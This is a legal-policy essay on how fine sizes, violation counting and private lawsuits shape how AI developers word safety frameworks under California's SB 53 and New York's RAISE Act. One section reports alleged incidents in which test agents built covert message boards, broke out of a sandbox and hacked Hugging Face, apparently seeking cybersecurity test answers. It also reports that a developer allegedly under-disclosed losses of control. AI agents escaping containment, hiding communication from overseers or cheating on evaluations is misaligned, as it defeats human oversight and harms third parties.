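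Once that happens, the company faces a different kind of uncertainty, about what the official will consider adequate. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that people who are unsure where the legal line lies may take too little care or too much, even when the penalty equals the harm they cause. A careless company may escape punishment, which weakens its reason to be careful. But extra care also reduces the chance of punishment, which gives a company a reason to do more than the law requires. People who are only slightly unsure of the line tend to overcomply, because the second effect is usually stronger. They tend to do too little when the outcome is close to random, because care then hardly reduces their chance of punishment.

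Under adequacy review, a developer's incentive to improve its safeguards can depend on how predictable the reviewer is. Suppose a better filter costs $10 million and would reduce the risk of a $600 million fine from 10% to 5%. The company saves $30 million in expected penalties, so it buys the filter. If the reviewer's decisions are so unpredictable that the filter reduces the risk only to 9%, the expected saving is $6 million and the company has no financial reason to buy it. The same reasoning applies to wording. If reviewers reliably prefer stated triggers to phrases such as "where appropriate", a company gains by rewriting its clauses. If it cannot tell what they prefer, precise drafting takes effort and exposes it to claims of breach without making approval much more likely.

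Raising the fine gives companies more reason to take any care that lowers their chance of being penalized, so larger fines can correct for some uncertainty. They can also lead companies to overcomply. A developer that fears a fine might delay a harmless model or publish less than it safely could. The commenter who predicted that companies would avoid talking about catastrophic risk was describing overcompliance with the ban on false statements.

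### Penalty, plaintiff and review standard

The views differ on three questions. One is what happens when the penalty rises and nothing else changes. People who expect cautious drafting predict vaguer frameworks, with the largest effect where the fines are largest. People who blame weak enforcement predict little change at $1 million, but expect that at some higher figure companies will make firmer promises because others will believe them. People who emphasise review expect a larger fine mostly to make companies care more about whatever the reviewer already checks.

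Who can sue may also affect wording. Only the Attorney General may seek SB 53's penalty, but two complaints in November 2026 invoked California's Unfair Competition Law: the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, and Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for advocacy groups against five developers. More potential plaintiffs would raise *d*, making specific clauses riskier but promises more believable. Private plaintiffs might also change what a company stands to lose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines another California disclosure law, notes that private plaintiffs can seek only an injunction or restitution under the Unfair Competition Law. A court order delaying a major release could easily cost a developer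 more than $1 million.

The effect of enforcement on wording also depends on whether the reviewer may reject a framework for promising too little. If not, a developer can lower its legal risk by removing detail, and the other views disagree only about whether the reduction is large enough to influence the developer. If the reviewer has that power, the effect depends on how the reviewer uses it. In the worked example, the specific clause is the better choice for the company only if the reviewer is more than seven percentage points more likely to fine the company over the discretionary clause than over the specific one.

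## Whether larger penalties make commitments more cautious

If large fines push companies toward vaguer frameworks, a legislature that wants precise commitments has a reason to keep its fines small. Legislators in California and New York cut their proposed fines between 2024 and 2026, in New York by 90%, but they gave other reasons for the cuts. The fines could also be much larger or smaller in practice than the amounts they settled on suggest.

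### How the penalties came down

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have linked the penalty to the cost of training a model. The bill, archived in AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have let the Attorney General seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. Those limits come to $10 million and $30 million if the computing power cost $100 million, and $100 million and $300 million if it cost $1 billion, so the maximum penalty would have grown with the industry's spending.

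The formula applied only if a violation killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that ignored its own protocol without causing any of these would have owed nothing under it. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) attributes this limit to input from the technology industry. SB 1047 also let courts consider the quality of a developer's protocol, and how it compared with those of similar developers, when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. SB 1047 therefore had both larger penalties than SB 53 and a check on weak promises that SB 53 lacks.

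In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not object to the size of the penalties, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 53 in July 2025, the bill still left the penalty amount blank. The committee's amendments added a scale of penalties based on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether the violation was dangerous. By September, legislators had replaced the scale with a single maximum penalty.

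| Type of violation | Maximum in the July 2025 amendments | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million for a first violation, $10 million for later ones | $1 million |

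The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change in penalties in September as a reduction from $10 million to $1 million, which is accurate for a developer that repeatedly and knowingly puts lives at risk. For less serious violations, the maximum went up. The maximum penalty for an accidental, harmless breach rose from $10,000 in the July draft to $1 million in the final law, and developers no longer have 30 days to correct a first mistake. Specific clauses are the easiest to breach by accident, so a lawyer who worries mainly about honest mistakes has more reason to avoid them under the final law than under the July draft.

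The committee said the September changes responded to the bill's opponents, who still objected. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for enforcement to focus on material failures. They argued about fairness to companies acting in good faith and did not claim that a smaller fine would make frameworks more precise.

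In July, the Chamber and its allies objected to a requirement to describe safeguards "in specific detail", which was the closest anyone came to an argument about wording. They wrote that a developer should not become "beholden to use specific mitigation techniques" just because its published protocol mentioned them, if a better technique was available. They also worried that the details would help attackers. The trade groups may have expected a large fine, but the bill still left the penalty blank when they objected, so the duty itself seems to have bothered them at least as much as the amount.

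The groups got much of what they wanted. The final law requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" each subject, and in September the groups thanked legislators for changing the level of detail. The late amendments also removed the planned audits, which would have checked compliance and identified any part of a protocol too unclear for the auditors to tell whether the developer had complied. Between July and September, legislators lowered the top penalty, relaxed the duty to give detail, dropped a check on unclear wording and added the words "comply with" to the central duty. Because all of these changed together, it will be hard to tell how much the penalty contributed if frameworks written under SB 53 turn out to be vague.

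New York's penalties have a similar history. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, depending on severity, as well as court orders to stop a violation (Willkie, 2025). Those amounts match SB 1047's percentages for a $100 million model. Governor Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She also reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The two sides settled on $1 million and $3 million, stakes that the New York Law Journal (2025) called "modest".

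Hochul's stated aim was consistency between the states. A press release from her office, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), spoke of building on California's law to create a "unified benchmark". The bill's sponsors tried to get more informative frameworks by changing the statute's wording. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists among their gains the words "handle" and "detail", which distinguish New York's drafting duty from California's. The sponsors lost a ban on releasing unsafe models in the same negotiations, and New York ended up with much lower fines than its legislature had voted for but a stricter drafting requirement than California's.

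### The ceilings in proportion

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. New York's $3 million maximum for later violations is 0.6% and 0.015% of revenue for the same two companies. The European maximum is 3% for both. To reach the European figure for the larger company, California would have to prove 600 violations and win the maximum for each. New York would have to prove 201.

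These ceilings give the smallest companies the laws cover the strongest incentive to write cautious frameworks. A developer with $500 million in revenue might have only a few lawyers and a single important model, so it has more reason to fear a fine than a company forty times its size that builds more capable models.

The penalties are also small compared with the cost of enforcing the law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, which it could not absorb without new funding. The department would have to win the maximum penalty twice a year to recover that. The actual cost may be lower, because the estimate includes work such as reviewing incident reports, which the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services. Even so, a public office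 with a limited budget is unlikely to bring many cases over small departures from a framework.

### How to count violations

All these comparisons treat one breach as one violation, though neither statute requires this. Suppose a developer releases a model in breach of two clauses of its framework and keeps selling it for 180 days. The table shows the most it could owe, assuming that New York applies its penalty for later violations to every violation after the first.

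| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | California maximum | New York maximum | New York maximum as a share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Each clause | 2 | $2 million | $4 million | 0.02% |
| Each day | 180 | $180 million | $538 million | 2.7% |
| Each clause on each day | 360 | $360 million | $1.08 billion | 5.4% |

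Depending on how violations are counted, New York's maximum penalty ranges from an amount negligible for the company to more than the 3% that the European Commission can impose. The counting rule changes the maximum more than a thousandfold, while the negotiations between Hochul and the legislature changed it tenfold.

A developer in New York could reasonably argue that each day it breaks its framework should not count as a separate violation. Morrison Foerster report that the amended Act imposes a separate penalty of $1,000 for each day that a large developer operates a model without filing a required disclosure statement. The developer could argue that legislators would have written a similar daily penalty for breaking a framework if they had wanted one. The state could reply that the disclosure penalty covers a single missing form, whereas a company that sells a model without the safeguards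 it promised decides again each day to break its promise.

California courts have sometimes counted many separate violations under other statutes. The state's consumer protection laws set a maximum of $2,500 per violation, but Johnson & Johnson owed about $302 million after an appeal in a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the court counted individual communications. Violations of a safety framework are harder to multiply this way, because the company publishes one document and might breach it through a single decision to release a model early. Courts can also reduce a total that is grossly out of proportion to the wrong, under the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

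How a law counts violations affects how lawyers would want to write a framework. If each broken clause is a violation, a company that lists ten tests separately and skips them all could owe ten penalties, while one that promises "a suite of appropriate tests" could owe one. If each day is a violation, promises about continuing conduct become riskier than promises about a single event. Failing to obtain an outside laboratory's report before release breaks a promise once, but a developer that promises to keep a filter running could break that promise every day until someone notices the filter is off. A cautious lawyer might accept a precise clause about what happens before release and insist on flexible wording for everything afterwards.

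Developers have to write their frameworks before any court has settled how many violations a breach counts as. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier for the two example clauses, the expected cost of the specific clause is $70,000 higher than that of the discretionary one if a breach is a single $1 million violation, and $12.6 million higher if it is 180 of them. A company that gives some weight to the second possibility will draft more cautiously than it would if it were sure a breach would count as one violation.

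### Severity, and costs other than the fine

Both states make the penalty depend on the severity of the violation, but neither explains how to measure severity. A judge could consider how much danger the breach caused, whether the company knew about it, how long it lasted, or how far the company departed from its promises. California's July scale would have set a figure for each combination of danger and knowledge. Under the final text, a developer can expect a smaller penalty for a harmless mistake than for a reckless release, but can't tell how much smaller.

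Scaling penalties by severity probably makes specific clauses less risky than they would be under a fixed fine. A company can breach a specific clause through a trivial departure, such as releasing a model an hour before a test report arrives, but it is unlikely to lose a case over a discretionary clause unless it did something seriously wrong. If the average penalty for a proven breach is $200,000 for the specific clause and the full $1 million for the discretionary one, the earlier probabilities give expected costs of $16,000 and $10,000. The specific clause's expected cost is still higher, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 8 under a fixed fine.

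A judge can also offset a high count of violations by setting a low penalty for each one, so 180 violations could lead to the same total as a single serious violation. This wide freedom is good for fairness but leaves the company's lawyers with little to rely on when they draft the framework.

A lawsuit can also cost a company a great deal beyond the penalty, for example through an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both listed injunctions among the Attorney General's remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for a civil penalty, so an official who wanted to halt a release would need to rely on another law. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, an order suspending a model responsible for a tenth of its sales would cost about $5.5 million a day in lost sales, which would exceed California's maximum penalty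 for one violation in less than five hours.

Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could be just as unwelcome. The Attorney General might obtain internal test results and messages in which staff argued about whether to release a model. Other plaintiffs could use whatever became public, and customers might leave.

These costs depend on whether a case starts and how far it goes, and they would be much the same whether the maximum fine were $100,000 or $10 million. They still give a company a reason to avoid specific wording, because a vague promise improves its chance of ending the case before it has to hand over its internal messages. Cautious drafting under SB 53 could therefore be a response to litigation in general, and cutting the fine further might do little to change it.

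### Privacy policies before and after larger fines

Nobody has yet compared safety frameworks under high and low penalties, but other fields offer some evidence. Privacy policies are a fairly close parallel because a company writes its own policy, regulators can hold the company to it, and its lawyers can choose between specific wording ("we share your location with these three advertisers") and vague wording ("we may share certain information with selected partners").

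The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the maximum fine in the United Kingdom from £500,000 to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If larger penalties made companies vaguer regardless of the other rules, privacy policies should have become less specific.

Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2020). They collected versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the GDPR took effect, from websites inside and outside the EU. They used automated text analysis to measure which data practices each policy covered, whether it met seven of the law's requirements, and how specific it was. Policies became considerably longer, covered more practices, and became more specific on average.

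Some cases fit the cautious-drafting prediction better than the average does. In a number of policies, the researchers found that wider coverage came with less specificity. A company that has to address a new subject can do so with a general sentence that commits it to little. AI developers could do the same with SB 53's list of ten subjects. Counting subjects or pages would miss this, since a framework can grow longer while its promises become looser.

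Other studies confirm that companies reacted to the GDPR but provide less evidence about how specific their policies became. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) monitored 6,579 popular websites across the EU's 28 member states. By the day the law took effect, 84.5% had a privacy policy, and 72.6% of those that already had one updated it around that time. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) examined more than a million policies from over two decades and found that policies had doubled in length, become harder to read, and consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies.

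The GDPR changed the penalty and the test for acceptable wording on the same day, so Linden and colleagues' results can't show whether large fines alone make companies more specific. The law also told companies what their policies had to contain and required clear and plain language. European regulators' guidance advised companies to avoid words such as "may", "might", "some" and "often". In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million, partly because its descriptions of why it used people's data were too vague. A lawyer who responded to the GDPR by making a policy vaguer would therefore have increased the risk of a fine.

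*Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia, Breaux and Norton, 2016) offers a more precise way to measure wording. It sorts vague terms into four groups: conditions such as "as necessary", generalisations such as "typically", modal words such as "may", and imprecise quantities such as "certain". It then develops a score for the vagueness of a whole policy and uses it to test whether government-mandated disclosures are less ambiguous than voluntary ones. The discretionary example clause would do badly on this measure, since it contains both "may" and "appropriate". But the study compares kinds of disclosure rule, not fines of different sizes, so it is more useful for understanding how disclosure requirements affect wording than how penalties do.

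The same four researchers also found a commercial reason to be precise. For *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (2016), they took vague terms from 15 privacy policies and asked people to compare statements that used them. In further surveys, people were less willing to share personal information as the wording became vaguer. AI developers' business customers might react to vague safety promises in the same way, though they have more than a privacy policy to judge a supplier by.

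### Canada's greenwashing amendments

Canada raised the penalties for misleading environmental claims (greenwashing) two years before it changed what companies had to prove. In June 2022, Parliament raised the Competition Act's maximum penalty for deceptive marketing by companies, which had been C$10 million, or C$15 million for later violations. The new maximum was the higher of that amount and three times the benefit the company gained. If the benefit couldn't reasonably be calculated, 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue was used in place of three times the benefit.

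The best-known withdrawals came only after further amendments on 20 June 2024. These required companies to base claims about a product's environmental benefits on adequate and proper tests. Claims about the environmental benefits of a business or its activities needed adequate and proper substantiation "in accordance with internationally recognized methodology", a phrase the amendments did not define. The company bore the burden of proof. From June 2025, private parties could also ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring their own cases, instead of relying on the Competition Bureau to act.

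The Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's largest oil sands producers, responded by removing everything from its website and social media accounts, blaming uncertainty about the new rules. In April 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the Competition Act changes. In May CPP Investments, which manages the national pension fund, abandoned its commitment to reach net zero emissions by 2050, citing legal developments in Canada among its reasons.

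This is probably the clearest case of legal risk making companies more cautious about public commitments. It is weak evidence that the size of the fine caused the caution, because the larger fine had already been in place for two years. The size may still have mattered in combination with the other changes. A penalty of 3% of revenue is easier to ignore when a regulator has to prove that a claim is misleading than when the company has to prove that the claim is sound, under a standard nobody has explained and possibly in a case brought by an environmental group. At the time, political and commercial pressures were also pushing banks and investors away from climate targets in countries that had not changed their laws.

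The Canadian government's response fits this reading. In its November 2025 budget, the government said that parts of the greenwashing rules were creating uncertainty for investors and leading some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. It proposed to remove the right of private parties to bring greenwashing cases and the rules' reference to internationally recognised methodology. It did not propose to lower the maximum penalty, and it kept the requirement that companies substantiate their claims.

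AI developers have fewer ways to reduce their exposure to penalties than Canadian oil companies did. An oil producer can delete its environmental claims and keep selling oil, but a large frontier developer in California has to publish a framework, so it can only loosen the wording or move its more ambitious promises into a voluntary document. The Canadian rules also protect a precise claim if the company has good evidence for it, whereas a duty to adhere to a published framework offers no such protection.

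## Who may sue: attorneys general, private plaintiffs and other routes

Canadian companies withdrew their environmental claims when private groups were about to gain a way to bring cases against them. AI developers face less of that risk under the new framework laws. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives the public a right to sue, and only each state's Attorney General can seek penalties under them. But officials and private groups can use older, more general laws, and in the autumn of 2026 both used them against OpenAI over the same incident.

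### How the plaintiff changes the risk

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Even with more staff, the office will have to choose its cases, and it is unlikely to sue over a test report that arrived an hour late.

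Companies can also negotiate with a public enforcer before anything goes wrong. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks summary of Politico's reporting, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments from the company, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A developer in regular contact with the Attorney General could explain why it had replaced a promised safeguard with a better one, and if it expected a sympathetic hearing, it might accept more specific wording in its framework.

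The developer cannot do this with private plaintiffs, because it doesn't know who they will be, and a settlement with one usually leaves the others free to sue. Plaintiffs' lawyers may also be paid only if they win. California courts can order a losing defendant to pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who enforced an important public right. This rewards lawyers for finding the breach that is easiest to prove, whether or not it is serious, and the specific example clause would make such a breach easy to find.

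The number of possible plaintiffs also affects the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose a single public enforcer has a 5% chance of discovering a breach and suing over it. If 20 private plaintiffs each had the same chance and decided independently, the chance that at least one would sue would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real plaintiffs read the same news and watch each other's cases, so the true figure would be lower, but the company could no longer count on everyone overlooking a small breach.

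The contrast between restrained officials and aggressive private lawyers is easy to exaggerate. Most state attorneys general must win elections, so they have a reason to act on a notorious incident however the company worded its framework. Some advocacy groups care more about changing a company's conduct than about fees, and would have little interest in suing over a late test report.

### California v. OpenAI

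In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of an experimental model. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) describes what followed in detail, drawing heavily on OpenAI's own technical report and an independent report by METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that stop its released models from pursuing high-risk hacking. OpenAI meant to seal the AI agents off from the internet, apart from an internal copy of one software tool. The agents turned the tool into a covert message board, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July. When it resumed testing two days later, the agents quickly built a new message board.

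On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face later reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI has told California that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later.

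Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, the office sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers interference with rights shared by a community.

Much of California Attorney General Bonta's case concerns what OpenAI told users and the public. He alleges that the company repeatedly assured them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The complaint calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and pressed ahead despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more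 than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits OpenAI made from the practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet assessed either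 side's account.

It is unclear whether Bonta is also relying on SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the violation of another statute, so a breach of OpenAI's published framework could form part of the case. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describes the alleged practices as both unfair and unlawful, which suggests that the state is relying on some other law. But the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Its introduction does not mention SB 53 or identify the "internal policies", and neither do the accounts by Smalley, Boone and Xinhua. The case therefore concerns safety promises, but it is too early to call it the first action to enforce a framework.

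Bonta would have had good reasons to prefer the older law in any case. It lets him seek injunctions, which SB 53's penalty section does not provide. The state also does not have to show that OpenAI violated a particular clause. It can argue that a practice was unfair, or that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

The penalty per violation is small, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. At $2,500 each, it takes 400 violations to equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for one violation, or 200 if both defendants committed each of them. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading assurance, a million customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. A judge could award far less, and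 must consider factors such as how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. The judge must also consider the defendant's net worth, which gives grounds for penalising a rich company more heavily.

District attorneys and some city attorneys can seek the same civil penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law as the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. A local prosecutor who sees the facts differently could still sue a developer that has good relations with Bonta's office.

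Florida has taken a similar approach without a framework law. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). In September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The pause also came soon after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

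### Promises and warnings outside the framework

A company can reduce its risk under the adherence duty by moving ambitious promises from its framework to a voluntary policy or a blog post. This gives much less protection from the Unfair Competition Law, which can apply to misleading statements wherever the company makes them.

The risk depends on the kind of statement the company makes. "We monitor every test" describes a present practice, so it is false if one test goes unmonitored. "We will monitor every test" is a promise, and breaking it later does not by itself prove that the company was dishonest when it made it. "We aim to monitor our tests appropriately" barely states a fact, and the company could argue that no reasonable person would rely on it, though the statement would still be hard to defend if the company did no monitoring at all. Lawyers who review blog posts therefore have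 some of the same reasons to prefer discretionary wording as lawyers who review frameworks.

SB 53's good-faith exception may not protect a developer from an unfair competition claim. If a developer announced a successful test because of a laboratory's mistake, the exception would probably excuse it under SB 53, but a prosecutor could still argue that the announcement was likely to deceive the public. The developer would reply that California courts do not allow unfair competition claims over conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. A court would then have to decide whether legislators meant to permit honest mistakes or only to exclude them from SB 53's own ban.

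Plaintiffs can also quote candid warnings in a complaint. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking to halt development of the most advanced models. Their complaint, filed by Platkin LLP, uses executives' statements as evidence that the companies knew of the dangers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

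AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The suit could make AI companies' lawyers wary of commitments that depend on what competitors do, such as a promise to adopt stronger safeguards if others adopt them. A company that announces such a policy on its own has not made an agreement with anyone, but its lawyers might still prefer a framework that doesn't mention rivals.

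These complaints are weak evidence of what the law requires, because plaintiffs can allege almost anything and courts may dismiss the cases. But they give a cautious lawyer reasons to object to a company's public reassurances and to its public warnings, at least in interviews, essays and voluntary policies, where the company could say nothing.

### Borrowing SB 53 in a private lawsuit

A private plaintiff seeking to enforce a safety framework would probably start with the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices. Under that ban, plaintiffs can "borrow" violations of another law as the basis for a claim, even if that law gives them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers base a claim on violations of the federal Truth in Savings Act even though Congress had repealed the Act's private right to sue.

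Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, had not sued over the attack on it, so LASST sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that it broke the state's computer crime statute. LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, either directly or through its agents, and is not seeking damages. To stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, LASST cites a new California law that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

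Plaintiffs have based unfair competition claims on less likely laws than SB 53. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a claim that OpenAI competes unfairly because ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence. A plaintiff relying on SB 53 could argue more simply that the statute requires a developer to comply with its own framework, the developer did not, and its conduct was therefore unlawful.

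On the text of SB 53 alone, the plaintiff seems to have the better argument. The developer would answer that legislators wanted a single public enforcer, and that private suits would defeat their purpose. But SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty for the Attorney General, and private plaintiffs would be seeking a different remedy. California legislators also know how to stop plaintiffs from using a violation of one statute to sue under another. The state's consumer privacy act provides that nothing in it can serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law, and SB 53 has no such provision.

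Standing, the right to bring a case, would be a bigger obstacle. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Most people lose neither when a developer skips a safety test. A hospital might argue that it paid for a model because the framework promised outside testing, but it would have to show that it relied on that promise. The specific example clause would make reliance easier to show, since few buyers could claim to have relied on "appropriate safeguards".

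Advocacy groups may also be able to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can have standing if it diverts staff time, separate from work on the lawsuit, to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the Hugging Face attack. A group that regularly monitors safety frameworks could try the same argument after finding a breach.

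Private plaintiffs can find it harder to sue in federal court. In September 2025, a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed an AI safety advocate's suit to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company added safety measures. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that the judge found no standing but allowed the plaintiff to revise four of the five claims.

Even a plaintiff who won might not gain much. The natural injunction would order the developer to follow its framework, but the developer could then amend the framework. Private enforcement could therefore lead the developer to replace a specific clause with a discretionary one, unless the judge found grounds for a broader order.

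Private plaintiffs have fewer options in New York than in California, because the RAISE Act bars private suits and New York courts are more reluctant to let plaintiffs base a claim on the violation of another statute. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), New York's highest court held that violating another consumer statute does not by itself support a private claim under the state's law against deceptive practices. A plaintiff would need to show that the developer deceived consumers. The same broken commitment could therefore lead to a private lawsuit in California but not in New York, and a developer that uses one framework in both states would probably draft it with California lawsuits in mind.

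### Negligence, securities and employee claims

A person injured by an AI system could sue the developer for negligence and cite its framework as evidence of what the developer should have done. American courts have long heard similar arguments about companies' internal rules. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle relied on the store's manual. The trial judge told jurors they could treat Wal-Mart's rules as evidence of what the company recognised as ordinary care.

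The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Jurors could consider the manual, but ordinary care is an objective standard, and a company may choose to do more than the law requires. The court wanted companies to be able to follow best practices without making those practices legal obligations. California's Supreme Court had taken a broadly similar position in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), where it treated an employer's safety rules as evidence of the proper standard of care, but not as conclusive.

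SB 53 makes a developer's own rules binding, which could affect negligence cases. California presumes negligence when a defendant violates a statute and causes the kind of harm legislators wanted to prevent to someone they wanted to protect. A plaintiff might argue that a developer that broke its framework violated SB 53 and should therefore be presumed negligent. The developer could rebut that presumption by showing that it acted as a reasonable company trying to comply would have acted. If courts accepted the plaintiff's argument, a specific clause in its framework would expose a developer to damages for deaths and injuries, which could be far larger than any penalty under SB 53.

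Investors misled by a company's safety statements can also sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud. They must show that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, that the statement was important to investors, and that it caused them a financial loss. Only people who bought or sold the company's securities can sue for damages under this rule.

Courts also dismiss claims over vague optimism, which they call puffery, because a reasonable investor would not rely on it. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned for violating the ethics code he had promoted. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them, partly because such a code is "inherently aspirational". The same reasoning would help a developer whose framework is full of phrases such as "we strive to".

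Concrete safety claims are riskier. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misrepresented its safety record, including its injury rates. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and it settled for $265 million. Securities law therefore gives lawyers a strong reason to prefer aspirational wording, especially at companies with many shareholders. But a precise statement does not carry this risk if it is true, and companies are not liable under the securities rule for honest mistakes, as they can be under SB 53's adherence duty.

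The only private claim that SB 53 itself creates lets protected safety staff sue if the developer retaliates against them for reporting something they had reasonable cause to believe. Specific wording makes reasonable cause easier to show, which helps the people inside the company who are most likely to notice a breach. A missed laboratory test would be enough under the specific example clause, but an employee would often have to argue under the discretionary clause that the danger itself justified the report.

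A whistleblower might also use the federal False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. If a developer knowingly billed a federal agency while hiding a breach of important safety terms in its contract, an employee could sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the recovery. A general promise in a public framework would not support such a suit unless it affected what the government agreed to pay for.

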